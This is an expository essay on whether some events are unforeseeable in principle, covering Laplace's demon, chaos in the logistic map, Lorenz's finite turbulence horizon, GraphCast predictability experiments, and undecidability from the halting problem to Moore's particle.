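# Structural Unpredictability in Complex Systems: When Unforeseeable Events Cannot Be Ruled Out in Principle

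## What it means for an event to be unforeseeable in principle

Structural unpredictability is the idea that nobody could have inferred certain events from a system's past or present, however much they knew about it. Versions of the idea appear in physics, mathematical logic, economics and evolutionary biology, and recently in arguments about AI agents that act on the live internet. Its defenders mean different things by it. Some mean questions that no computer program can settle, some mean the way people change their behavior after hearing a forecast, and others mean possibilities that nobody yet has a word for. Opponents reply that every surprise results from missing information. Comparing these positions requires a few concepts from physics and the philosophy of science, most of which developed around an essay that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814.

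### Laplace's intellect

Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that can carry out any calculation with this knowledge. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

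The image combines two separate claims. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix every later state. Its truth doesn't depend on anyone calculating anything. Predictability is about whether someone can calculate what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* holds that, for humans and other finite agents, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic world can be far too large for anyone inside it to measure and compute, and the entry adds that even an infinite intelligence would lack the computing power if it were part of a world like ours. Conversely, a world with probabilistic laws can contain very predictable things. A lump of radium decays at a dependable rate even if no law fixes when any single atom will decay. The philosopher Maar, who separates four senses of determinism,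 likewise concludes that the thesis about the world can withstand criticism, although the thesis about prediction is probably false.

The step from "the laws fix the event" to "someone could know it" needs extra premises. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents them as three powers of the demon: he can compute anything arbitrarily fast, he has the true law of motion, and he can measure the starting state exactly. The paper then describes two apprentices who share only the demon's computing power in full. The Senior Apprentice also has the true law, but her measurements are slightly off. The Freshman Apprentice has inexact measurements and a law that is only nearly right.

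### States, grain and predictors

The apprentices' test case, a pond of fast-breeding fish, is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, in whatever variables one chooses. For the pond, it is one number, x, the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The state space is the set of all states the system can be in, here every number from 0 to 1. For a box of gas, a state in the most detailed description gives the position and velocity of every molecule, so the state space has enormously many dimensions.

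Few forecasts describe a system in full detail. Most rely on coarse-graining, which groups detailed states into classes that a simpler description treats as the same. Frigg and colleagues, for example, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and ask only which bin the pond's density falls in. The choice of classes strongly affects which events count as foreseeable. An engineer can forecast the pressure of a gas without knowing where any one molecule will be. Similarly, "the pond will be less than half full in week 20" and "the density in week 20 will be 0.941785" are different events, and one may be foreseeable when the other is not.

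A predictor is whoever or whatever makes the forecast, such as a person, a committee or a weather model. "Unforeseeable in principle" only has a definite meaning once three facts about the predictor are specified: what information it has, how much it can compute, and whether it is inside or outside the system. People tend to forget the third. An observer outside a pond can write down a forecast about the fish without disturbing them. But an economist who publicly predicts a bank run is part of the economy, and depositors can react to the prediction.

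Without these specifications, arguments shift from one claim to another. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey of how wholes acquire properties their parts lack, notes that writers on the subject move between "difficult to predict", "impossible in practice" and "impossible in principle", which are different claims. His own historical examples show how easily this happens. Experimenters discovered superconductivity, quasicrystals and the quantum Hall states without theorists having predicted them, although by his account the theorists knew the laws governing the microscopic parts. Particular physicists with limited computing power and imagination failed to make these predictions, which leaves open whether a predictor with the same laws and unlimited computation would have missed superconductivity too. Theorists did predict a few new states, including topological insulators, but McKenzie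 points out that they used simplified models, never the full microscopic description of a specific material.

### Chaos, worked through

The most familiar reason for failed forecasts in a deterministic system is chaos, the exponential growth of small differences between starting states. The Freshman's law for the pond is about the simplest example there is. Mathematicians call it the logistic map:

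x′ = 4x(1 − x)

x is this week's density and x′ is next week's. The factor x stands for breeding, and the factor (1 − x) for starvation as the pond fills up. A density of 0.3 goes to 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, and then falls to about 0.022. No chance is involved, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 gets the same numbers.

Now suppose that the true density was 0.300001 and the forecaster measured 0.300000.

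| Week | Forecast from 0.300000 | Truth from 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

By week 20 the forecaster expects a nearly full pond, but the pond is nearly empty. We can see why if we write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. Then 4x(1 − x) becomes 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle. An error in the angle therefore doubles exactly at every step, while an error in x doubles on average, because the conversion from angle to density stretches errors in some places and squeezes them in others.

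After n steps, an initial error e has grown to roughly 2ⁿe. The forecast is worthless once the error is about as large as the whole interval, which happens when n is near log₂(1/e). That takes 20 steps for an error of one in a million and 40 for one in a million million. The time after which a forecast is no longer accurate enough for its purpose is its prediction horizon. Each week of the pond forecast uses up one binary digit of the starting measurement, the rate that numericjungle (2026) gives for this map. Cook calculates in *The tent map* that, for a close relative of the logistic map, a computer that stores the starting value to 53 binary digits has used them all after 53 steps, even if it makes no rounding errors.

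Making the instrument a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten weeks, and each further thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Some finite accuracy is therefore enough to forecast any given week, however distant, but no single finite accuracy is enough for every week. It is less clear whether this holds for real fluids, since turbulence may impose a horizon that better data cannot push back. The demon measures exactly, so it can forecast the pond for any week.

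### What chaos adds to ordinary error

The philosopher of science Werndl (2009) argues in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* that growing errors do not set chaotic systems apart, although physicists and philosophers often say they do. Errors also double at every step under the rule x′ = 2x, but its values simply grow towards infinity, and nobody calls it chaotic. Nor do chaotic systems always magnify errors over a given period. The standard measure of error growth, the Lyapunov exponent, is an average over infinite time, so it can be positive even if errors sometimes shrink. This happens in the pond's third week, when the density is 0.5376. The map is almost flat at that point, and the next step cuts a small error to less than a third of its size. Werndl cites numerical work that finds similar periods in the Lorenz equations, the weather-inspired model from which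 much of chaos theory grew.

Her own answer depends on keeping two concepts of unpredictability apart. On one of them, a system is unpredictable when any bundle of possible starting states spreads out wider than the accuracy the forecaster wants. That is what happens in the table above, and plenty of non-chaotic systems manage it as well. The other concept is about probability: a system is unpredictable when knowing the starting bundle makes a future event, for practical purposes, neither more nor less likely. Chaos, she argues, brings unpredictability of this probabilistic kind. She defines chaos as mixing, the property that any bundle of states eventually spreads through the state space like a drop of ink through a glass of water. For a mixing system, take any event B that a forecaster wants to predict, any earlier observation A with non-zero probability, and any tolerance ε. If A lies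 far enough in the past, then

|p(B given A) − p(B)| < ε

so the old observation has become approximately irrelevant to B.

Let B be the event that the pond is less than half full. Over the long run, the logistic map puts the pond below half in half of all weeks. Someone who measured the density to one part in a million can predict B better than chance for about twenty weeks. After that, the right probability is one half, the same as for someone who knew only the pond's long-run average. On Werndl's account, events sufficiently far apart in time in a chaotic system are practically as independent as coin tosses, though recent measurements remain useful for prediction. Her definition of chaos is one of several that disagree on borderline cases (some require a positive Lyapunov exponent, which mixing does not), but the irrelevance result follows from mixing, whether or not one calls it chaos.

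A forecaster who knows the true law can still give reliable probabilities for a chaotic system. Frigg and colleagues demonstrate this with the Senior Apprentice, who replaces her single inexact measurement of a fish pond with a cloud of 1,024 possible starting densities and applies the true law to each. Her cloud spreads, but the probabilities she draws from it remain reliable. The Freshman runs the same cloud through the logistic map, which differs from the pond's true law by no more than about 0.005 in a single step. After two and four weeks, his probabilities are still close to hers. After eight weeks, for the starting point in their simulation, the two clouds hardly overlap, and he gives high probability to things that do not happen. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a small error in the law does more harm than a small error in the data. Other philosophers deny that any such effect threatens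 forecasts like those of the weather, and one simulation of a fish pond cannot settle the dispute. Either way, the Freshman's forecasts fail because he does not know the true law, and knowing it would correct them.

### Four forecasting tasks

"Can it be predicted?" combines several questions. A forecaster can try to name the outcome, for example, that the density in week 20 will be 0.942. She can give probabilities over a list of outcomes, as the Senior Apprentice does with her bins. She can rule outcomes out, which is often easier and sometimes enough. Under the logistic map, for instance, a pond with a density at or below 0.1 this week cannot have one above 0.36 next week. She can also list the possible outcomes in the first place.

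Listing the possible outcomes gets the least attention because choosing a model usually settles the list. Describing the pond by one number between 0 and 1 limits the outcomes to values in that interval, which leaves out the arrival of a heron, an algal bloom, or a developer pumping out the water. Such an omission affects every later judgment, because the probabilities must add up to one over the listed outcomes, and ruling out an outcome means removing it from the same list. A forecaster who suspects an omission can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list", and try to estimate its probability. The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes a stronger claim about evolving systems, that their possibilities are "unprestatable" and nobody could complete the list before they arise.

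### A working definition

An event is structurally unpredictable for a given predictor if no amount of information about past and present states would let that predictor infer it, or even describe it. The term has no settled meaning in the literature. Some authors call chaotic systems unpredictable in principle, but this definition deliberately excludes them.

The phrase "any amount of information" excludes events that people failed to foresee only because a sensor was broken or a document was secret. It also excludes chaos like the pond's, since for any date, a precise enough measurement would allow a prediction. However, the definition sets no minimum on the predictor's computing power, so it is easy to meet with a weak predictor such as a pocket calculator, for which nearly everything is structurally unpredictable. How interesting a claim of structural unpredictability is therefore depends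 on the predictor it names, and the claims worth arguing over concern predictors that can run any algorithm for any length of time.

An event that happened by pure chance would satisfy the definition. If no law fixes when a radium atom decays, no predictor could infer the moment from earlier states. Whether the world contains such chance is an open question in physics and philosophy. The more surprising claim is that some events are structurally unpredictable even where the laws fix everything, or where chance is irrelevant. The last three rows of the table below list possible sources of such unpredictability and describe how each would affect a forecast if its defenders are right. An example of an uncomputable question is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running.

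| Source of unpredictability | Name the outcome | Give probabilities over listed outcomes | Rule outcomes out | List the possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Fails until the data arrive | Works if the law is right | Works for whatever the known facts exclude | Works |
| Chaos | Fails past the horizon | Works, but past the horizon only long-run frequencies remain | Past the horizon, works only for states the system never visits | Works |
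| Uncomputable questions | Every algorithm fails in some cases | Works as a judgement of odds, which no algorithm can turn into the right verdict every time | Every algorithm fails in some cases | Works, since the answers are yes and no |
| Reactions to the forecast | Fails if the forecast reaches someone able and inclined to defy it | Fails if that person acts on the published odds | Fails if that person can do what the forecast excludes | Works |
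| Possibilities not yet describable | Fails | Fails, except for a lump sum on the catch-all | Works only through general laws such as the conservation of energy | Fails |

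## The view that every surprise is missing information

On the missing-information view, an event surprises people because they lack facts that already existed and that either fixed the event or gave it a definite probability. For example, a bridge collapses without warning, and investigators later find a crack that no inspector had seen. Because the view allows for real chance, someone who holds it need not be a determinist. They only have to deny that anything is left to explain once the facts and probabilities are known.

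The physicists Caves and Schack (1997), in *Unpredictability, Information, and Chaos*, make the view measurable. For them, an outcome is unpredictable when someone cannot reliably say which of several alternatives is the actual one. The future has no special place in this. Two friends who haven't heard the result of last night's horse race can bet on it today, and they are as uncertain as they were before the race. If alternative j has probability pⱼ, the missing information in bits is

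H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Before a race between eight evenly matched horses, three bits of information about the winner are missing. If there are only two horses and one has a 90% chance of winning, about 0.47 bits are missing, and if the winner is certain, none are.

Caves and Schack then ask where the missing bits are. They use "archive" to mean a record, independent of the event, from which someone could work out the result in advance. In one of their examples, a New Mexico farmer's pest treatment fails if it rains within a day. Tomorrow's thunderstorm has an archive in today's atmosphere. With fine enough measurements, the weather service could solve the equations for the air and tell the farmer whether to spray. A horse race may have an archive too, but nobody has a model for identifying which facts to collect, and Caves and Schack leave it outside science for now.

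In a chaotic system, the missing information exists but is very hard to obtain. Suppose the logistic map models the fish population of a pond. Whether the pond will be less than half full in twenty weeks is at most one bit of information, and today's population already contains that bit, at about the twentieth binary digit. Someone selling a few fish would have no reason to measure the population that precisely. Caves and Schack call unpredictability "strong" when the missing information costs far more to get than it is worth. Defenders of the view can therefore agree that an event was unforeseeable in practice and still deny that it was unforeseeable in principle.

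### Quantum chance

Caves and Schack find that in quantum mechanics the missing information is not stored anywhere. Their example is a vertically polarized photon that meets a beam splitter, a device that sends light down one of two paths according to its polarization. When the splitter is set at 45 degrees, the theory gives each path a probability of one half, so one bit of information is missing. But "vertically polarized" is already the most complete description of the photon that the theory allows, so there is nothing further to look up. If the experimenter adds a vertical splitter after the first, then another at 45 degrees, and so on, each one produces a new bit. Caves and Schack call this absolute unpredictability.

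A defender of this view can reply that the missing information exists but is hidden. Physicists have long proposed "hidden variables", facts beneath the quantum description that settle which way the photon goes. According to the Bell inequalities, mathematical results that have been tested in experiments, hidden variables can match the observed statistics only if they are nonlocal, which means that separate particles can't each carry their own record. A single record would have to coordinate everything in the universe, and perhaps nobody could ever consult it. Caves and Schack let readers decide whether that is worse than plain chance. The choice makes little difference to forecasting, because a record that nobody can read can't improve a forecast.

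The better reply relies on the view's clause about probability. If an experimenter sends a thousand photons at the 45-degree splitter, she can be confident that between 450 and 550 will take the first path. For each photon, she can list both possible paths, give their exact odds, and rule out a third, but she cannot predict which path it will take. Quantum chance is thus an exception to the claim that facts fix every event, but a mild one that the careful form of the view already allows for.

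### Choosing the right variables

Another argument for the view concerns the level at which people describe a system. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, treats dice and radioactive decay as truly random but attributes much of the remaining unpredictability to how people pose their questions. The air molecules in a room move too chaotically to follow, but the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of the same air obey a simple law, pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Someone who studied only the molecules might call the room unpredictable because they had picked the wrong variables.

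The gas law works because the pressure on a wall is the sum of a vast number of separate collisions, and their irregularities nearly cancel. For N independent contributions, the relative fluctuation is about 1/√N, so with 10²² molecules it is about one part in 10¹¹.

Sornette, a physicist who has long studied financial crashes, thinks that the same approach works in far messier systems. Before many large transitions, he argues, recovery from small shocks slows down, fluctuations grow, and the parts of the system become more correlated. He compares these signs to symptoms from which a doctor can see that a patient needs treatment, but not when he would collapse. He says that if one measures each run of losses from peak to trough, the largest form a class of their own with an identifiable cause, such as herding or borrowed money, even though crashes look like freak outliers in daily returns.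 He cites warnings that his group gave before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before falls in the Chinese stock market. He and Dmitry Chernov also examined more than 500 industrial and other disasters and found that organizations had repeatedly suppressed the danger signs. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its O-ring seals rose sharply in the cold, but managers went ahead with the launch at 2 °C.

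This is good evidence that many surprises were avoidable, but weaker evidence that all of them were. Sornette chose the successful forecasts himself, and we can't calculate a hit rate from them without a count of false alarms. We also can't learn how many disasters come without warning by studying only those in which somebody hid one. Changing the variables also changes the question, so a pension fund that knows a market is fragile still doesn't know whether to sell on a particular day. The argument does mean that anyone who claims to have found a limit to prediction has to show that it isn't specific to one poor choice of description.

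### Hayek's patterns

The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted the distinction between levels but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. In a 1964 essay he argued that a theory of a complex phenomenon, such as a market, can predict the general pattern that will form, but that nobody can gather all the facts that determine the particular events within it. For instance, an economist may be able to predict that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats, but not which family will fail to find one. On this view, Sornette's advice to look for better variables would not help anyone identify that family in advance.

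The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has recently applied this argument to artificial intelligence, against people who hope that AI could make central planning work. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of his working paper, reports that he builds on Hayek's claim that explaining or predicting events in a sufficiently complex system is an "actual impossibility." His main example is a challenge in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare in the following year. The models did "only slightly better" than chance. Sunstein also gives the example of romantic attraction, because whether two people fall for each other may depend on the weather that morning or on something that happened in childhood.

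Although Sunstein uses the word "impossibility", he concedes the main point of the missing-information view. He allows that an AI might predict even the most complex phenomena if it could "know everything about everything", and he says that AI fails for lack of data, "not because it is AI". He also grants that a powerful system with a rich enough dataset might give an accurate range of probabilities, although he thinks that for some questions the range will never narrow much. His argument is about the difficulty of collecting enough data. The family challenge is consistent with that argument, but the results of 160 teams working from one dataset can't distinguish between facts that nobody collected and facts that don't exist. Sunstein has given no reason to think that anything is unforeseeable to a predictor with unlimited data.

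### Lorenz's converging series

The gas law holds because one molecule's path makes almost no difference to the pressure. In a turbulent fluid, however, small motions affect large ones, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on how quickly this happens is a hard test for the missing-information view. According to Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Within a finite time, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random, and reducing the error cannot lengthen that time.

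We can reproduce the core of the argument with a little arithmetic. A turbulent flow contains swirls, or eddies, of every size from the largest down to the smallest that friction permits. In the standard theory of turbulence, which goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the typical speed of an eddy grows as the cube root of its size ℓ. Its turnover time, the time it takes to go round once, is its size divided by its speed:

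τ ∝ ℓ / ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3)

Small eddies therefore turn over faster than large ones. An eddy of half the size takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time.

Now suppose that a forecaster can measure only the largest eddies, whose turnover time is T. An error in the motions just below that size will spoil her forecast of the largest ones after roughly T. She buys better instruments and can now measure eddies half as large. The error has to start lower down, and it takes about 0.63T to spoil the half-size eddies and then a further T to spoil the largest. Her horizon has grown from T to 1.63T. The next halving adds 0.63 × 0.63T, or 0.40T, and each one after that adds 0.63 times as much as the one before. The total is a geometric series:

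T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

In a simple chaotic system like the pond, by contrast, each halving of the error buys the same amount of time.

| Number of halvings | Time the last halving adds (turbulence) | Total horizon (turbulence) | Weeks added so far (pond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00T | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63T | 1.63T | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40T | 2.03T | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25T | 2.28T | 3 |
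| 6 | 0.06T | 2.60T | 6 |
| 10 | 0.01T | 2.69T | 10 |
| Without end | Shrinks to nothing | 2.70T | No limit |

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, express the same contrast in terms of the error in velocity. Let δ₀ be the initial error and Δ the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. For chaos with a growth rate λ, the horizon is

(1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

which increases without limit as δ₀ shrinks to zero. For turbulence, if T₀ and U₀ are the turnover time and speed of the largest eddies, it is roughly

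(T₀/U₀²)(Δ² − δ₀²)

and setting δ₀ to zero leaves a finite number. Errors in turbulence don't have one growth rate. The smaller they are, the faster they grow. (If Δ equals U₀, this estimate gives a horizon of about one turnover time instead of 2.7. Both derivations are rough, and neither fixes the constant in front.)

The physicist Tim Palmer named this the real butterfly effect to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of chaos. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates it with a weather model that forecasts seven days ahead. If each halving of the model's grid adds half as much time as the previous one, an infinitely powerful computer would extend the forecast to only fourteen days. He calls the limit singular because a forecast with exactly zero error in its data could potentially extend forever, while any error, however small, leaves the same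 finite horizon.

For a fluid like this, no finite accuracy of measurement is enough to predict the detailed state of the flow beyond the horizon. That state is therefore structurally unpredictable for any predictor with imperfect measurements, no matter how much it can compute. Defenders of the missing-information view can't reply, as they can with the pond, that some finite accuracy would have been enough.

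### Below the smallest eddy

In real fluids the series stops, because viscosity, the friction within the fluid, smooths out all motion below a certain size. For errors smaller than the velocities at that size, Valadão and colleagues expect ordinary chaos to return. Better data would then start to help again, at a steady but very slow rate. The accuracy needed depends on the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is, which for a moderate wind is at least about a billion. By their formula, forecasting for one more turnover time of the largest eddies would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of about e^31,600, which means some 13,700 more decimal digits in every measurement.

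Long before that, she would run into thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules that disturbs the smallest motions. Valadão and colleagues simulated its effects with a shell model, a simplified model of turbulence that keeps one velocity for each scale of motion. They started two copies from exactly the same state and subjected them to different thermal noise. The copies drifted apart, and once the difference reached the scales of the turbulent eddies, it grew at the same rate as in the noiseless model. At high Reynolds numbers, the disturbance spreads from the molecules to an eddy of any given size in about that eddy's turnover time.

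A defender of the missing-information view can correctly say that thermal noise is also missing information, about the molecules, and that Laplace's demon would have it. But the required information now includes the position and velocity of every molecule in the air, and at that scale quantum chance limits what there is to know. If that chance is real, turbulence can amplify its effects to the scale of the weather, and the view must then rely on its clause about probability for events far larger than a single photon.

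The theory has a stranger side, which physicists call spontaneous stochasticity. It is easiest to see with two specks of dust in an idealized fluid that has no viscosity. Kolmogorov's cube-root rule also governs how fast they separate. In suitable units, if r is the distance between them,

dr/dt = r^(1/3)

Suppose they start at the same point, so r = 0. In one solution, they stay together forever. In another, r = (2t/3)^(3/2), and they part at once. They can also stay together for any length of time and then part. All these solutions follow the same law from exactly the same starting state, so even the demon could not predict which one would happen.

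Mathematicians can restore a unique answer by adding a little noise to the specks' motion, or a little viscosity to the fluid. When both shrink towards zero, the result depends on which vanishes first. The specks stay together, as expected, if the noise vanishes first, but if the viscosity does, their separation remains random even in the limit of no noise and follows a definite probability distribution. No actual fluid has zero viscosity, so this does not prove that nature is indeterministic. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* suggests that the equations of three-dimensional fluids may have the same defect, so that states identical in every practical sense diverge in finite time. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the singular limit was a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion.

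### Tests of the two-week limit

The atmosphere may not behave like Lorenz's fluid. In 1969 he estimated prediction horizons of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for the highs and lows on a weather map, and a few weeks for the largest patterns. These estimates depend on how energy is divided among the scales of motion. If small eddies carry enough energy, they turn over quickly, the series converges, and the horizon is finite. If energy falls off steeply enough toward smaller scales, turnover times stop shrinking, so each halving adds the same amount of time and the horizon can be extended indefinitely, as it can for the pond.

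The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he combined the equations of a two-dimensional fluid with an energy distribution that belongs to a different kind of flow. When the paper pairs each type of flow with its proper distribution, predictability is limited in one and unlimited in the other. The atmosphere seems to be a mixture, with the steep distribution at the scale of weather systems and the shallow one at smaller scales. Leung studied such a mixture in simplified models and found that the steep part strongly damps the fast growth of small errors. That fast growth may appear only in global models that resolve a few kilometres. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of regional weather. If so, the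 forecaster's problem is ordinary missing data.

Machine learning has recently given researchers a more direct test. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps. Because it is differentiable, researchers can calculate how a small change to the starting state would alter the forecast error many days later. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to find better starting states in hindsight. They ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process. Across 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, the average error ten days into the forecast was 86% lower than without the adjustments, and every start time improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set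 of 61 forecasts, tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill lasted 33. Earlier estimates of the limit of predictability had ranged from about 15 to 23 days.

The changes were about as large as typical errors in observing the atmosphere, so they plausibly corrected real mistakes. But some of the adjustment evidently compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design, the error fell by only 21% at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the changes had only corrected real mistakes, they should have helped both models equally.

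Palmer raises a further doubt about such models, citing an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the usual initial error by a factor of 1,000. The small-scale errors then grew very rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz would have predicted, but not in Pangu-Weather. A model that lacks the real butterfly effect seems poorly suited to measuring it. Vonich and Hakim answer that they checked their forecasts against the actual weather, so the skill can't be an artifact of the model. They suggest that small errors in the real atmosphere may have little influence on large patterns.

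Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens that answer. They left the starting state alone and tuned GraphCast's internal weights separately for each of 36 start dates in 2017. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%. Tuning the starting state cut it by 79%, and tuning both cut it by 80%. In the terms that Frigg and colleagues used for the demon's apprentices, one can make the forecast fit by changing either the data or the law, and one can't tell from a good fit which was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With that restriction, the reduction in GraphCast's error from tuning the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. They now say that overfitting makes their earlier reading of the 30-day result less certain.

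The experiments show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month when someone who already knows the outcome adjusts its inputs, but not that anyone could have measured those inputs beforehand. Extending the forecast horizon from two weeks to 30 days would also be consistent with Lorenz's central claim that the horizon is finite.

### Forecasts past the horizon

Even if Lorenz was right about the weather, much of the missing-information view still holds. A forecaster who can't predict the outcome past the horizon may still have reliable odds. In the shell-model studies that Valadão and colleagues review, researchers ran the same starting state many times with different noise. Individual runs were unpredictable, but the distribution of results did not depend on the strength of the noise or the Reynolds number. Weather centres already forecast with odds. Palmer explains that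 they typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and relief agencies send supplies ahead of a storm once the share of runs that contain it passes a preset threshold.

Sornette's advice about variables also holds up. ECMWF, the European weather centre, notes that some large, slow phenomena, such as El Niño, remain predictable over long periods even though small-scale errors grow fast. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in Lima on a given day four months from now may still be able to make a useful forecast for the season.

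The list of possible outcomes also remains complete. Every state that a turbulent atmosphere can reach is some combination of wind, pressure, temperature and moisture, and all of those variables were in the equations before the forecast began. A hurricane that appeared in none of the 50 runs would surprise meteorologists, but it would be a known kind of event that the state space already included. It is less clear whether a physical state space also includes every kind of event that people care about.

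## The view that some questions about a fully known system cannot be computed

Suppose a forecaster knows a system's law and its exact starting state, and can run any program for as long as she likes. According to a view from mathematical logic, she still has no general method for answering certain yes-or-no questions about the system's future. Logicians call a class of questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently found the first example, which concerns computer programs, in 1936. Most later results about physical systems derive from it.

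### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers stops, while one that searches the whole numbers for an odd multiple of four runs forever, because no such number exists. For other programs, it is harder to tell. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. At the time, nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in 1995 showed that it would run forever.

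Solving the halting problem requires a single algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, after a finite time, whether the program would stop. A forecaster who runs the program will see it stop if it does, but can't conclude that it never will, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

Turing's proof that no such algorithm exists takes four steps.

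1. Suppose that someone has written a checker, H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always answers "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. The text of a program is data like any other, so a programmer can give a program its own text as input.
3. Use H to build a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P would do with its own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
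4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The argument uses a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Each cell shows whether the row's program stops or runs forever when given the column's text. D differs from the first program in the first column, from the second program in the second column, and so on down the diagonal. D therefore matches no row, which contradicts the assumption that every program has one.

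The theorem is about the whole class of programs, and ingenuity can still settle a single case, as Wiles's did. The Collatz conjecture is a single case that remains open. It says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. John Conway showed in 1972 that this kind of question is undecidable for a family of similar rules. But as *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out, the Collatz rule is one fixed member of that family, so Conway's result does not directly make the conjecture undecidable.

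A particular set of axioms can still fail to settle a single case. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024), a survey published in *Physics Reports* in 2025, describes a program that lists every theorem that follows from the axioms and stops if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are sound, the program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. In 2016, Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia built an explicit example for the standard axioms of set theory, using an idealized computer with 7,910 internal states.

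### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician H. G. Rice extended the result about stopping to all non-trivial questions about a program's behavior, meaning those whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. He proved that no algorithm can answer any such question correctly for every program.

The usual proof shows that answering any of these questions would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose we had a detector for programs that print "Hello". For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "Hello". The new program prints "Hello" exactly when P stops, so the detector would tell us whether P stops. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues note that a perfect antivirus program therefore cannot exist. Other writers have used these theorems in arguments about what a complete physical description settles and about whether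 anyone could contain an advanced AI system.

The theorem covers only what a program does, not properties of its text such as the number of lines, which an algorithm can easily count. The behavior of many particular programs is also easy to establish. The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", so an antivirus program could stop every harmful file by blocking any file it was unsure about, if its users accepted that it would block some harmless ones too.

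### Moore's particle

Moore began carrying these results into physics by arguing that little about chaos is hard once the starting point is known exactly. The fish pond from the logistic map illustrates this. The angle θ doubles each week, so if we write θ as a binary fraction of half a turn, its digits move one place to the left each week. The pond is less than half full in week n exactly when digits n + 1 and n + 2 of the starting angle are the same. A starting density of 0.3 gives the digits 0.001011…, so the pond is below half at the start, above half for the next three weeks, and below half in week 4. Predicting a distant week requires many digits of the starting angle, but the forecaster only has to look them up.

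Questions about the pond's whole future can be easy too. If the fraction is rational, its digits eventually repeat, and she can read through the repeating block to find out whether the pond will ever stay below half full for, say, five weeks in a row.

Moore extended the rule so that each step rewrites a few digits as well as shifting them. This is enough to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. At each step it may rewrite the symbol, change its internal state, and move one place left or right. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Moore wrote the tape and the internal state as a single string of digits, endless in both directions, with a point marking the machine's position. The digits to the left and right of the point give the two coordinates of a location in a square, so each step of the machine moves the location.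 Shifting the tape stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and rewriting a symbol moves the location to a different block. The halting state corresponds to certain digits next to the point, and so to one region of the square, A. The machine halts exactly when the location enters A.

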